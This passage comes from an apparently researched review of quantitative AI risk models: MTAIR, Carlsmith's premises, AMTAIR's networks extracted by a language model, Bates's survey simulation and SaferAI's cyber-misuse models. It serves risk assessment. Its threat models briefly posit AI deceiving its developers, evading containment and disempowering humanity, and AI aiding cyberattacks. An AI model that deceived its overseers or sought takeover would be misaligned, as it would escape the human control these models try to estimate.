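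Researchers who model AI-enabled cyberattacks have also adopted Bayesian networks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) prefers them to trees, partly because trees are worse at handling shared causes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each attack scenario as a network, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using networks to decide when a risk has become intolerable.

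### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) started with a map of the key hypotheses and disagreements about AI risk and the relationships between them, without numbers. It built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main "cruxes", the disagreements on which people's conclusions about AI risk depend. According to *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team reviewed the literature and consulted experts to make the map. One part covers the analogies and general assumptions people use when they think about intelligence. The team also built a first software version that could take in probability estimates.

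The later quantified model is much narrower. The team built it in Analytica, a program for drawing quantities as nodes, connecting them with arrows and calculating the results. The model has about 150 objects, but its core is still Carlsmith's six premises. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of Carlsmith or his reviewers.

A second part of the model covers the outside view, which means judging a claim by how similar claims have turned out. Its considerations include whether advanced AI would be like a second intelligent species, how often past arguments for human extinction have been right, and how well people have predicted transformative technologies. Some of these appear as nodes on the diagram but are not used in the calculation. Users are meant to think about them before entering their own number. A reader who counts the nodes will therefore overestimate how much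 of the debate the model quantifies.

A third part combines the two views using weights the user chooses. Suppose the premises give 9%, the outside view gives 1%, and the model takes a weighted average. The result is 7% if the premises count three times as much as the outside view, and 5% if they count equally. The participants in the discussion recommended equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the model's default setting did.

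One illustrative set of inputs gives a risk of 0.37%, while the reviewers' median gives 9.15%. The model seems to get the second figure by multiplying the median answers to each premise, which gives about 10% with the published answers of the ten reviewers who answered at least five of the premises. The median of those ten reviewers' totals is only about 3%. As with the superforecasters, multiplying medians can give a very different figure from the median total.

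The article does not rank the inputs by how much they affect the result, but the reviewers' answers allow a rough ranking. The next table starts from Carlsmith's 5.1% and replaces one of his answers at a time with the lowest and then the highest answer from nine reviewers. It leaves out Thorstad as an outlier.

| Premise | Reviewers' range | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 10–90% | 0.8–7.1% |
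| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 50–90% | 3.2–5.8% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 15–80% | 1.9–10.3% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 10–95% | 0.8–7.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment of humanity | 20–95% | 2.6–12.2% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 50–98% | 2.7–5.3% |

Premises 1 and 4 change the total by the largest factor, about nine, while premise 5 changes it by the most percentage points. Thorstad's answer to premise 3 alone would cut the total to about 0.01%. But changing one answer at a time is misleading when answers are correlated, as those to premises 3 and 5 were. Changing both together gives totals from 1% to 24%, a wider range than changing any single premise gives.

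The MTAIR model can also replace each number with a range based on how much the reviewers disagreed. The article gives the formula that shows what dependence does in this case. If x and y are two uncertain probabilities, then

average of x × y = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y

where the covariance is positive if x and y tend to be high or low together. For any two of the five steps in the earlier example, the averages multiply to 0.25 and the covariance is 0.16, so both steps happen 41% of the time. The article acknowledges that the covariances between Carlsmith's premises are probably not zero, but the model leaves them out.

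The reviewers' answers suggest that this matters, since multiplying their average answers to the six premises gives 5.5%, whereas averaging their separate totals gives 10%. The gap comes from people such as Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave high answers to almost every premise. When the model draws an answer to each premise independently, it often pairs a pessimist's answer to one premise with an optimist's answer to the next, a combination few reviewers hold.

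### Networks extracted by a language model

Drawing a Bayesian network by hand can take an expert days. Meyer's (2025) master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to build a network from a written argument. A language model first lists the argument's main claims and which of them influence which. People can check this structure before the system generates a question for every probability the network needs. The language model then takes each probability from the text or, where the text gives no figure, infers it.

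The thesis's main test was Carlsmith's report. As the chapter *AMTAIR* describes, the system turned the report into 23 nodes joined by 29 arrows and generated more than 100 probability questions. Some are redundant, because it generated separate questions for the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. Still, Carlsmith gave probabilities for only six premises, so the language model had to supply most of the other probabilities.

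One of its nodes is the decision to deploy a possibly misaligned system, which has two parents:

| Incentives to build | AI deceives its developers | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 0.90 |
| Strong | No | 0.75 |
| Weak | Yes | 0.60 |
| Weak | No | 0.30 |

The table is plausible and shows more than a single premise could. Meyer uses the overall probability of deployment, 70%, to estimate the effect of mandatory safety certification. If certification cut the probability of deploying a misaligned system to between 10% and 20%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from about 5% to 1.2%. Meyer attributes the 70% to Carlsmith's original model, but it is not one of Carlsmith's six figures. The closest is 65% for premise 4, which also requires a trillion dollars of damage. The policy estimate depends partly on a language model's reading of Carlsmith.

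The extracted numbers also contain errors. The network gives human disempowerment a probability of 20.8%, which is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises. It should be 5.4%, the product of the first five. The network then gives catastrophe a 95% probability if disempowerment occurs and none otherwise, which implies a risk of about 20%, but it lists the risk as 5%. A three-node practice example, in which rain or a sprinkler can make the grass wet, also has a mistake. Its tables imply that the sprinkler is on 32% of the time and the grass is wet 45% of the time, but the output swaps the two figures.

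Another problem is how AMTAIR fills in probabilities that are still missing. It uses the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible, so a yes-or-no factor about which nothing is known gets 50%. Whether such estimates are conservative, as Meyer calls them, depends on the structure of the network. Five independent steps set to 50% each give a 3% risk if all are required and a 97% risk if one is enough.

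### How much depends on the text and how much on the reader

Two people can draw different networks from the same text. An appendix to the thesis *The Validation Frontier* uses a two-sentence passage arguing that advanced AI will probably seek resources and try to preserve itself, with catastrophic results unless people align it carefully. One reader draws a chain of three nodes, from advanced AI through unaligned goals to catastrophe. Another draws five nodes, with resource-seeking, self-preservation and failed alignment as three direct causes of catastrophe. The appendix describes both networks as reasonable. If every node is a yes-or-no factor, the first reader has to estimate 5 probabilities and the second has to estimate 14.

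Meyer also had two people, Johannes and Jelena Meyer, independently extract networks by hand. They agreed on roughly 85% of the main causal links and about 70% of the nodes, but their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6. For a paper on the dangers of near-term AI, their estimates of the same conditional probability differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could take wording like the paper's claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" to mean anything from 40% to 70%.

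This suggests that the main structure comes largely from the text, while the numbers depend heavily on the reader. But two readers is a very small sample, and an argument as orderly as Carlsmith's is easier to extract than most. The appendix reports that AMTAIR's probabilities were within 15 percentage points of expert estimates in 70% of cases, but the main chapter says that comprehensive validation has yet to be done. Language models also add some variation, since two runs on the same document can give different results.

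Meyer's second chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, attributes six premises to Carlsmith, with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. Several of the premises and numbers differ from his. The listed probabilities multiply to 6.4%, but the chapter gives the total as 5%, which is Carlsmith's figure.

The system's main advantage is speed. It processed the paper on near-term AI in under two minutes, while each human reader took four to six hours. This makes it practical to extract nodes from the same text many times and see which ones keep appearing. The system is less useful for estimating probabilities unless someone checks each number against the source.

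### The price of another factor

If every factor is a yes-or-no question, a factor with k parents needs a table with 2ᵏ rows. Three parents require 8 probabilities and ten require 1,024. Leaving out arrows keeps the tables small, and a modeller who can find one common cause that accounts for the dependence between factors needs far fewer numbers. Allowing for any pattern of dependence among five yes-or-no steps takes 31 numbers. With one shared cause it takes 11, one for the cause and two for each step. Assuming independence takes only 5.

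Most current models of AI risk assume that their factors are independent, perhaps because this is convenient. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a 2026 workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, give an example of how this assumption fails. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection, so a modeller should not treat success at these two steps as unrelated. But the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, because n parameters have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five steps have 10 pairs, and the 23 nodes extracted from Carlsmith's report have 253.

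Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical argument for fewer parameters. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and many participants doubted that it could support very detailed models. A large network may look more accurate while its result depends on dozens of poorly grounded guesses. Adding the dependencies explicitly may not help, because the modeller has to estimate the strength of each one, and that estimate may be too uncertain to improve the model.

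The five-step example shows how serious this last problem is. The total depends greatly on how strongly the shared cause affects the steps:

| Probability of each step with and without the shared cause | All five happen |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 30% |

A modeller who doesn't know which of the last three rows is right can say only that the risk is between 9% and 30%. That range is still better than 3%, which is correct only if the shared cause has no effect, and not knowing the size of the effect is a poor reason to assume it is zero.

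The modeller could shorten the model by replacing the five steps with one question about whether all of them will happen. That removes the ten pairs, but the forecaster then has to account for the dependence mentally, and Bar-Hillel's experiments suggest that people overestimate conjunctions when they judge them as a whole. A better way to reduce the number of parameters is to keep the steps that people disagree about and add one or two causes that affect many of them. In *Discussion*, another chapter of the thesis, Meyer suggests "AI research culture" as such a cause, because it might influence both how fast AI advances and how much developers invest in safety.

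Meyer also recommends calculating the highest and lowest results that different correlations would allow. For the five steps, the results range from 0% to 50%. That range is too wide to settle much, but it gives readers a reason not to take 3% at face value. The workshop's participants favoured building several models with different structures and comparing their results.

### Feedback that a network cannot hold

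A Bayesian network must be "acyclic", meaning that its arrows never lead back to where they started. Suppose that accidents lead governments to tighten regulation and that regulation makes accidents less likely. A modeller who drew both arrows would need to know the probability of regulation to calculate that of an accident, and vice versa, and the two tables might not fit any consistent set of probabilities. AMTAIR instructs its language model to note feedback loops, "though they must be represented as DAGs", meaning directed acyclic graphs. If a text describes a loop, the system has to break it somewhere.

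The usual solution is to give each factor a separate node for each period, so two factors tracked yearly for ten years need twenty nodes. Accidents in 2027 can then influence regulation in 2028, which influences accidents in 2029, and no arrow goes backwards in time. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible, but it greatly increases the number of parameters and the uncertainty.

Leaving out the feedback can make a large difference. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% a year, or 65% over ten years. Suppose also that each year brings a separate 30% chance of a smaller accident that frightens governments into regulating, and that regulation cuts the risk to 2% in every later year. The ten-year risk is then 37%, and a modeller who assumed that nobody would react would estimate nearly double that.

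The MTAIR team attributes this mistake partly to "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much others will do to prevent a disaster they can see coming. One reason for the bias is that people confuse warnings with predictions. "This will happen unless we act" is a warning, and it becomes a poor forecast if the listener ignores "unless we act". The team's example is the Cold War, in which bitterly opposed powers avoided nuclear war.

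Feedback can also increase the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% in the first year, but each year without one encourages companies to give AI systems more control, which adds two percentage points to the next year's risk. The risk over ten years is then 69%, whereas a model that kept the first year's 2% would give 18%. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers, like defenders, adapt, sometimes within a single attack. So a critic who claims that a model's estimate is too high because it lacks feedback needs to say which reactions are missing.

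A missing loop also does less harm if the forecaster has already allowed for people's reactions. Carlsmith's diagram has no node for regulation, but when he chose 65% for premise 4, he considered that earlier, smaller failures might prompt a response. Someone who adds regulation to his model and multiplies the 65% by the chance that regulation fails will count the same response twice. To avoid this, they would first need to estimate how likely the damage would be if nobody responded, which Carlsmith did not do.

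## Replacing single numbers with ranges

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about what numbers to give a model's factors, taking the factors and the connections between them as given. Carlsmith handled it by trying a few low and high inputs. A more systematic method is to give each factor a range of possible values, draw one value at random from each range, multiply the values, and repeat thousands of times. This produces a spread of results, and anyone who wants a single figure has to decide how to summarise it.

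*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applies this method to Carlsmith's premises. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts on the EA Forum as Froolow, put the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation whose own central estimate was 15%. It later won $25,000 in Open Philanthropy's contest, although Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

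### The survey and the simulation

The Future Fund wanted to know the risk if AGI arrives, without Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, and it treated deliberate misuse as a separate problem. Bates therefore collected new estimates from readers of LessWrong, the EA Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| If AGI arrives, and given the steps above | Average of all 42 | Average of the 14 experts |
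|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
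| *Product of the six averages* | *18.7%* | *29.6%* |
| *Overall risk, when asked directly* | *23.2%* | *39.1%* |

To make one simulated forecast, Bates picked a respondent at random for each of the six steps, took that person's answer to the step, and multiplied the six answers. Bates did this 5,000 times. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

Bates thinks most people expect high and low answers to cancel out, but they do not when the answers are multiplied. Six answers of 60% give a product of 4.7%. If the fifth is 10% instead, the product drops to 0.8%, and raising the sixth to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%. One low answer is therefore enough to make a simulated forecast low, and a forecast is high only if all six answers are fairly high. Bates inferred that people interested in AI risk had been systematically overestimating it.

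### The model for the method

Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the universe has so many stars that it ought to contain many civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. People usually make the argument with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears.

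Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show how giving each factor a single number can mislead. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of 1 in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because some draws make civilisations so rare that an empty galaxy is likely.

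"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" found the same pattern with real estimates. Drawing each factor of the Drake equation at random from the published figures gave a mean of 53 million civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 100, with a 30% chance that the expected number was below one. The paper's own, wider ranges gave a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32, with a 52% chance that the expected number was below one. Given these numbers, it should not be very surprising to find no other civilisations in the galaxy.

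In the invented case, the expected number of civilisations is 100 with or without the ranges, but the ranges changed the chance of there being none at all. The mean can stay the same while that chance changes because a galaxy may hold no civilisations or millions of them, and a few possibilities with very many civilisations can keep the mean high. An AI catastrophe of the kind Bates considers happens once or not at all, so the expected number of catastrophes equals the probability of one.

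Ted Sanders, co-author of the ten-factor forecast for 2043, made much the same objection in the comments on Schukraft's announcement. Sanders thought it made sense to distinguish the expected number of civilisations from the chance that there are none, but that it made almost no sense to split a probability into "probabilities of probabilities" and then take a geometric mean. After rereading the essay, Sanders found the method more reasonable as a way of pooling people's forecasts.

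The comparison with the Fermi paradox counts against the 1.6% figure. To estimate the chance of an empty galaxy, Sandberg and colleagues calculate how likely emptiness would be under each possible set of values, then take the ordinary average. Averaging Bates's 5,000 forecasts the same way gives a 9.7% risk of catastrophe.

### Two uncertain factors

An example with two factors shows what ranges do and do not change. Suppose a catastrophe needs two conditions, and we think each has a probability of either 0.01 or 0.99, with even odds. The average for each is 0.5, so using single numbers gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25%. With ranges, the possible totals are as follows.

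| | The two factors are independent | The two factors are always both low or both high |
|---|---|---|
| Both low: total 0.01% | 25% of cases | 50% of cases |
| One low, one high: total 0.99% | 50% of cases | never |
| Both high: total 98% | 25% of cases | 50% of cases |
| **Mean total** | **25%** | **49%** |
| **Median total** | **about 1%** | **anywhere from 0.01% to 98%** |

In the independent case, three quarters of the totals are below 1%, so one could truthfully say that we probably live in a low-risk world. The mean is still 25%, the same as with single numbers. This holds for any independent factors, by the covariance formula applied earlier to Carlsmith's premises. Ranges can greatly lower the median, but they lower the mean only if the factors tend to move in opposite directions. If the factors move together, as in the last column, the mean rises.

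The survey follows the same rule, though this is hard to see in the essay because the simulation seems to have cut the risk from 18.7% to 9.7% on the mean and to 1.6% on the headline measure. Bates calculated the 18.7% using the geometric mean of odds for each step, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100% than an ordinary average does. A commenter predicted that multiplying the ordinary averages would reproduce the simulation's mean. Bates tried it and got 9.74%, against 9.65% from the 5,000 forecasts. The difference between 18.7% and 1.6% therefore comes from the averaging method, not the ranges.

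### Which average to take

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To take the geometric mean of several odds, one multiplies them and takes the root (the square root for two, the cube root for three). The result can then be converted back into a probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and does not know which to trust. The ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

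Ross Rheingans-Yoo argued in the discussion that the geometric mean is the wrong rule for someone who has to act on the answer. Suppose you win a bet only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you have no idea which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the ordinary average is 25%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, you gain $5 on average. If you used the geometric mean of the odds instead, you would put your chance of winning at about 9% and refuse the bet.

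Another commenter found the same problem in the essay's own results. The simulation gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than the headline figure for all worlds.

Bates replied that the essay was really about the whole distribution, and that neither average was a good substitute for it. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean and was not sure there was a principled reason to choose one average over the other. That is a large concession, because the choice moves the estimate from 1.6% to 9.7%, which is not strikingly different from the Future Fund's 15%.

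There are good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds to pool the considered opinions of several people. Jaime Sevilla, commenting on the prize, pointed out that it has performed best at combining people's forecasts of complex events. The ordinary average can also give one person too much influence. If nine experts out of ten think an event practically impossible and the tenth thinks it certain, the average is still about 10%. These reasons don't apply to a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, such as the two coins you might be holding, and Bates describes the simulated forecasts as possible worlds of this kind.

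A few extreme answers can also easily shift the geometric mean. A single answer of 0% would make it zero, so Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. As a result, somebody who wrote 0.1% had more influence than somebody who wrote 0%. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation overlooked in the essay.

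### Answers that belong together

Sevilla thought the averaging rule was a minor fault compared with the assumption that the answers to the six steps are independent. The simulation mixes optimists' and pessimists' answers, as the MTAIR model does. A commenter gave an extreme example in which one forecaster gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Shuffling their answers between the two lowers the mean total to 2.6%.

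Bates agreed that this was the strongest argument against the method, but doubted that it made much difference in practice. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would produce, mostly because of the step about how hard alignment is. Bates also kept each respondent's six answers together, multiplied them, and compared the results.

| Way of getting a total from the survey | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
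|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the answers of different respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Ask respondents for the overall risk | – | 23.2% |

Bates concluded that shuffling might roughly halve the estimate, which is tolerable when people are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. But with the ordinary average, correcting for this is enough to raise the risk from below the Future Fund's 15% to above it.

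The last column has a larger gap. Averaged by the same rule, the respondents' answers to the six steps imply a risk of 2.3%, but their answers to the undivided question give 23.2%. This gap appears when each person's answers are multiplied separately. Multiplying the average answers instead gives 18.7%, which is close to 23.2%, so Bates thought the survey internally consistent. Bar-Hillel's experiments suggest that the direct answers may be too high, and the multiple-stage fallacy suggests that the products may be too low. The simulation uses only the answers to the steps, so it cannot show whether either is true.

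Almost everyone in the survey put the overall risk above 1.6%, as did all 44 people who answered Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI risk, so it is odd to call 1.6% the community's best guess. Bates replied that nearly all experts on extraterrestrial life had also been wrong before Sandberg and colleagues' work. But those experts had mistakenly drawn a conclusion about empty galaxies from an average number of civilisations. The survey respondents gave the probability of catastrophe directly, and a simulation based on their other answers does not show that they made a similar error.

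### No disjunctive model to analyse

The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world also depends on the catastrophe needing every step. If either condition were enough, the same two independent factors, each equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.99, would give a total probability of 2% in a quarter of cases and at least 99% in the rest. The mean would be 75% and the median 99%, so we would probably live in a world where catastrophe is nearly certain.

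Several commenters objected on these grounds. One expected that applying the same survey and simulation to a list like Soares's of things that must go right would give a much higher risk, and thought that answer would be just as biased. Bates replied that there was no explicit disjunctive model to analyse. For the essay, Bates had searched the EA Forum and LessWrong for work that gave a probability to each step towards catastrophe. That criterion excluded influential writing by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and left only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. Bates had also asked forum members for other models in *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*. Their suggestions included the MTAIR project, which Bates hoped would provide a better structure, but its quantified model kept Carlsmith's premises at its core.

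The reply is a fair defence of the choice of model but a weaker defence of the conclusion, because the lack of a published rival is no evidence that catastrophe needs all six steps. Bates did test a version that merged some steps to leave four. Very low-risk worlds became less common, although the headline figure hardly changed. That version still assumed that catastrophe requires every step. Bates accepted that the essay dealt only with parameter uncertainty, and narrowed some of its claims to catastrophes from out-of-control AGI after a commenter complained that they were too broad.

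### What the mean and the distribution are for

Bates's best argument for looking at the whole distribution is an example in which you have bought a house with a 10% chance of catching fire in any year. A builder then tells you that an electrician named Smith wired some of the local houses, and that Smith's houses have a 50% chance of fire while the others have a 1% chance. If Smith wired about 18% of the houses, your average risk is still 10%, but you now have a reason to find out who wired yours.

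Some invented costs show what each summary is good for. Suppose a fire would cost you $100,000, and that for $6,000 you can replace the wiring and reduce the risk to 1%. Over one year:

- If you do nothing, your expected loss is 10% of $100,000, or $10,000.
- If you rewire without asking who did the work, it is $6,000 plus 1% of $100,000, or $7,000.
- If you first find out and rewire only a Smith house, it is about $2,100.

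The mean is enough to show that rewiring beats doing nothing. The geometric mean of odds is 2.3%, which would put the expected loss from doing nothing at $2,300 and make the rewiring look like a waste of money. The mean is therefore the right number for deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The full distribution is needed to show that knowing the electrician's name is worth up to $4,900, because the name would be worth nothing if every house had the same 10% risk.

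Bates similarly concluded that organisations funding work on AI risk should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, because a low-risk world might not need trillions of dollars' worth of protection. In the simulation, the most useful question to answer was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. Bates thinks we are very likely in a safe world if the chance of containing it is about 60% or better.

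This advice depends on a distribution of what research could reveal, which the survey may not provide. Rheingans-Yoo pointed out that a mean risk of 10% can come from an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. Learning which possibility is true is worth almost nothing in the first case and a great deal in the last.

Another commenter imagined two respondents who both put the chance of survival at 50%. One thinks something like a coin toss in 2040 will decide the outcome, so no research beforehand could help. The other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and expects research to show which. The survey would record 50% for both. The spread in its results comes from differences between people and doesn't measure how unsure each person is. Some of Bates's respondents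 said their real answer to a question had two peaks, but the form accepted only one number.

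## Choosing scenarios and steps in models of AI misuse

In 2022, Bates found only one explicit model of AI catastrophe to analyse. Researchers have since built models of AI misuse for AI developers and regulators. The top events in these models are less dramatic than Carlsmith's, such as the annual dollar damage from cyberattacks.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one reason for the interest in modeling AI risks. Under the Code, signatories that develop the most advanced models are expected to estimate and model systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts do not agree on what they are. Developers therefore have to decide which scenarios to model and how to divide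 them into steps.

### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method in December 2025 and tried it out on cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps:

1. Choose a small set of scenarios to represent a field of risk.
2. Divide each scenario into factors.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI (the baseline).
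4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate how capable an AI system is.
5. Estimate how each factor changes when attackers have an AI system with a given benchmark score.
6. Combine the estimates by random sampling.

Each cyber model calculates

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The total damage is $100 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the success rate by 50%, and the damage per success by 10%, the total rises to about $238 million. Someone who considered only the change in the success rate would have expected $150 million.

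As with Carlsmith's premises, multiplying averages underestimates the total if the factors rise and fall together. SaferAI acknowledges that a higher success rate would probably attract more attackers, but its models leave out this link.

### Nine scenarios out of 560

SaferAI describes a scenario by its attacker, its target and the type of attack. Attackers range from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. SaferAI's example lists allow 560 combinations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. SaferAI favoured attacks that have been common, and removed unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks in which it expected AI to make little difference.

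SaferAI's models suggest that AI raises the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This does not mean that AI raises the risk of seven in nine kinds of cyberattack, because attacks where AI was unlikely to matter had been removed.

SaferAI admits that favouring common attacks creates a bias towards the past. It considers this reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months, since new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk in that time. The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody makes today. Multiplying a baseline of zero attackers by any increase still gives zero, so the modeller has to invent an absolute number.

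### How finely to divide an attack

The models split an attack's probability of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 broad goals. An attack succeeds only if every stage in the model succeeds, so this part is conjunctive, like Carlsmith's model. SaferAI leaves out a stage if the attack could succeed without it, or if another stage already accounts for its failure.

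*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains the benefits and drawbacks of dividing an attack into smaller steps. Questions about smaller steps are easier to answer and to match to a benchmark, and they show which stage is holding attackers back. However, an expert estimating whether a state agency will get into a network can draw on how often such agencies have succeeded by any route, while a model that lists particular routes will miss others. Experts may also picture different routes when they answer, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen. SaferAI therefore avoids splitting a step when there are data on its outcome but not on how attackers achieve it.

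When a stage can succeed in more than one way, SaferAI uses an OR gate if attackers can try every method and a "CHOICE" gate if they can try only one. With two independent methods that each work 40% of the time, the OR gate gives a 64% chance of success and the CHOICE gate gives 40%. Modellers can also add a "leak" term, which is the chance of success by a route the model does not list. A leak of 10% would raise the 64% to 68%. SaferAI recognises that this term is important but sets it to zero for simplicity.

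Each estimate takes only the previous stage as given, not all the earlier ones. SaferAI argues that this does not change the total because an attack needs every stage. That is true if attackers must complete every earlier stage to reach the next, but SaferAI also says that its stages need not follow the order of the attack. In the earlier example of five steps with a shared cause, this shortcut gives a total of 23% instead of 30%. The error should be smaller in SaferAI's models because every estimate already assumes a certain type of attacker and level of AI.

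### Where the estimates came from

SaferAI took its baseline figures from public data and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To test this kind of review, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test was small and did not cover whether a reviewer would notice a missing stage. The mechanics who looked at the pruned fault tree for a car were much worse at noticing missing branches than this reviewer was at noticing false probabilities.

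To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated the factors of only one model, for ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert estimated ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability, defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set.

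For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

To save work, SaferAI did not ask how AI would change any probability that was already at least 85%. If AI raised one such probability to 100%, the model's total would increase by less than a fifth, but if it raised four of them from 85% to 100%, the total would nearly double.

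For each simulated outcome, the computer picks one expert at random and uses that expert's answers for all the factors. This keeps the correlation among an expert's answers, so someone who expects AI to help attackers at every stage produces some very high totals. Bates's main simulation lost this correlation by mixing different people's answers.

SaferAI's method does less to represent an expert's doubts. An expert who is unsure whether AI is much use to criminals may overestimate every factor or underestimate every factor. The models do not statistically link the ranges that one expert gives for different factors, so these errors will tend to cancel out in the simulation when they should compound.

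### The results and the estimators

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that can solve every task in the benchmarks. It reports that the 2025 AI increased the risk, most of all for phishing by amateurs, and that the hypothetical system generally increased it further. No factor was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any of them.

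The estimated risk fell in two scenarios at the 2025 level: ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by states. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the fall seems to come from how it gave its ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI fits a curve with the mean

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

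Suppose a quantity's baseline is most likely 5 but could be anywhere from 1 to 50, which gives a mean of 11.8. The language model then estimates that with AI the quantity is most likely 6 and certainly between 4 and 8, which gives a mean of 6. The most likely value has gone up, but the mean has almost halved because the new range is narrower and more symmetric. SaferAI found that the language model often narrowed skewed ranges in this way.

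In the model for small firms, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Three of the four main factors are quantities, and if all three were 70% lower, the total would be lower by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The results for the other eight scenarios might therefore have been very different with human experts, though the comparison does not show whose estimates were right. SaferAI itself advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

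### What the models leave out

Many participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were concerned about coverage. A set of scenarios that includes only a fraction of what could go wrong may underestimate the total risk, so many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds. Nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where the catalogues of attacks are relatively good. SaferAI had hoped to estimate total risk, but found that credible estimates required very detailed scenarios, which limited how many it could cover.

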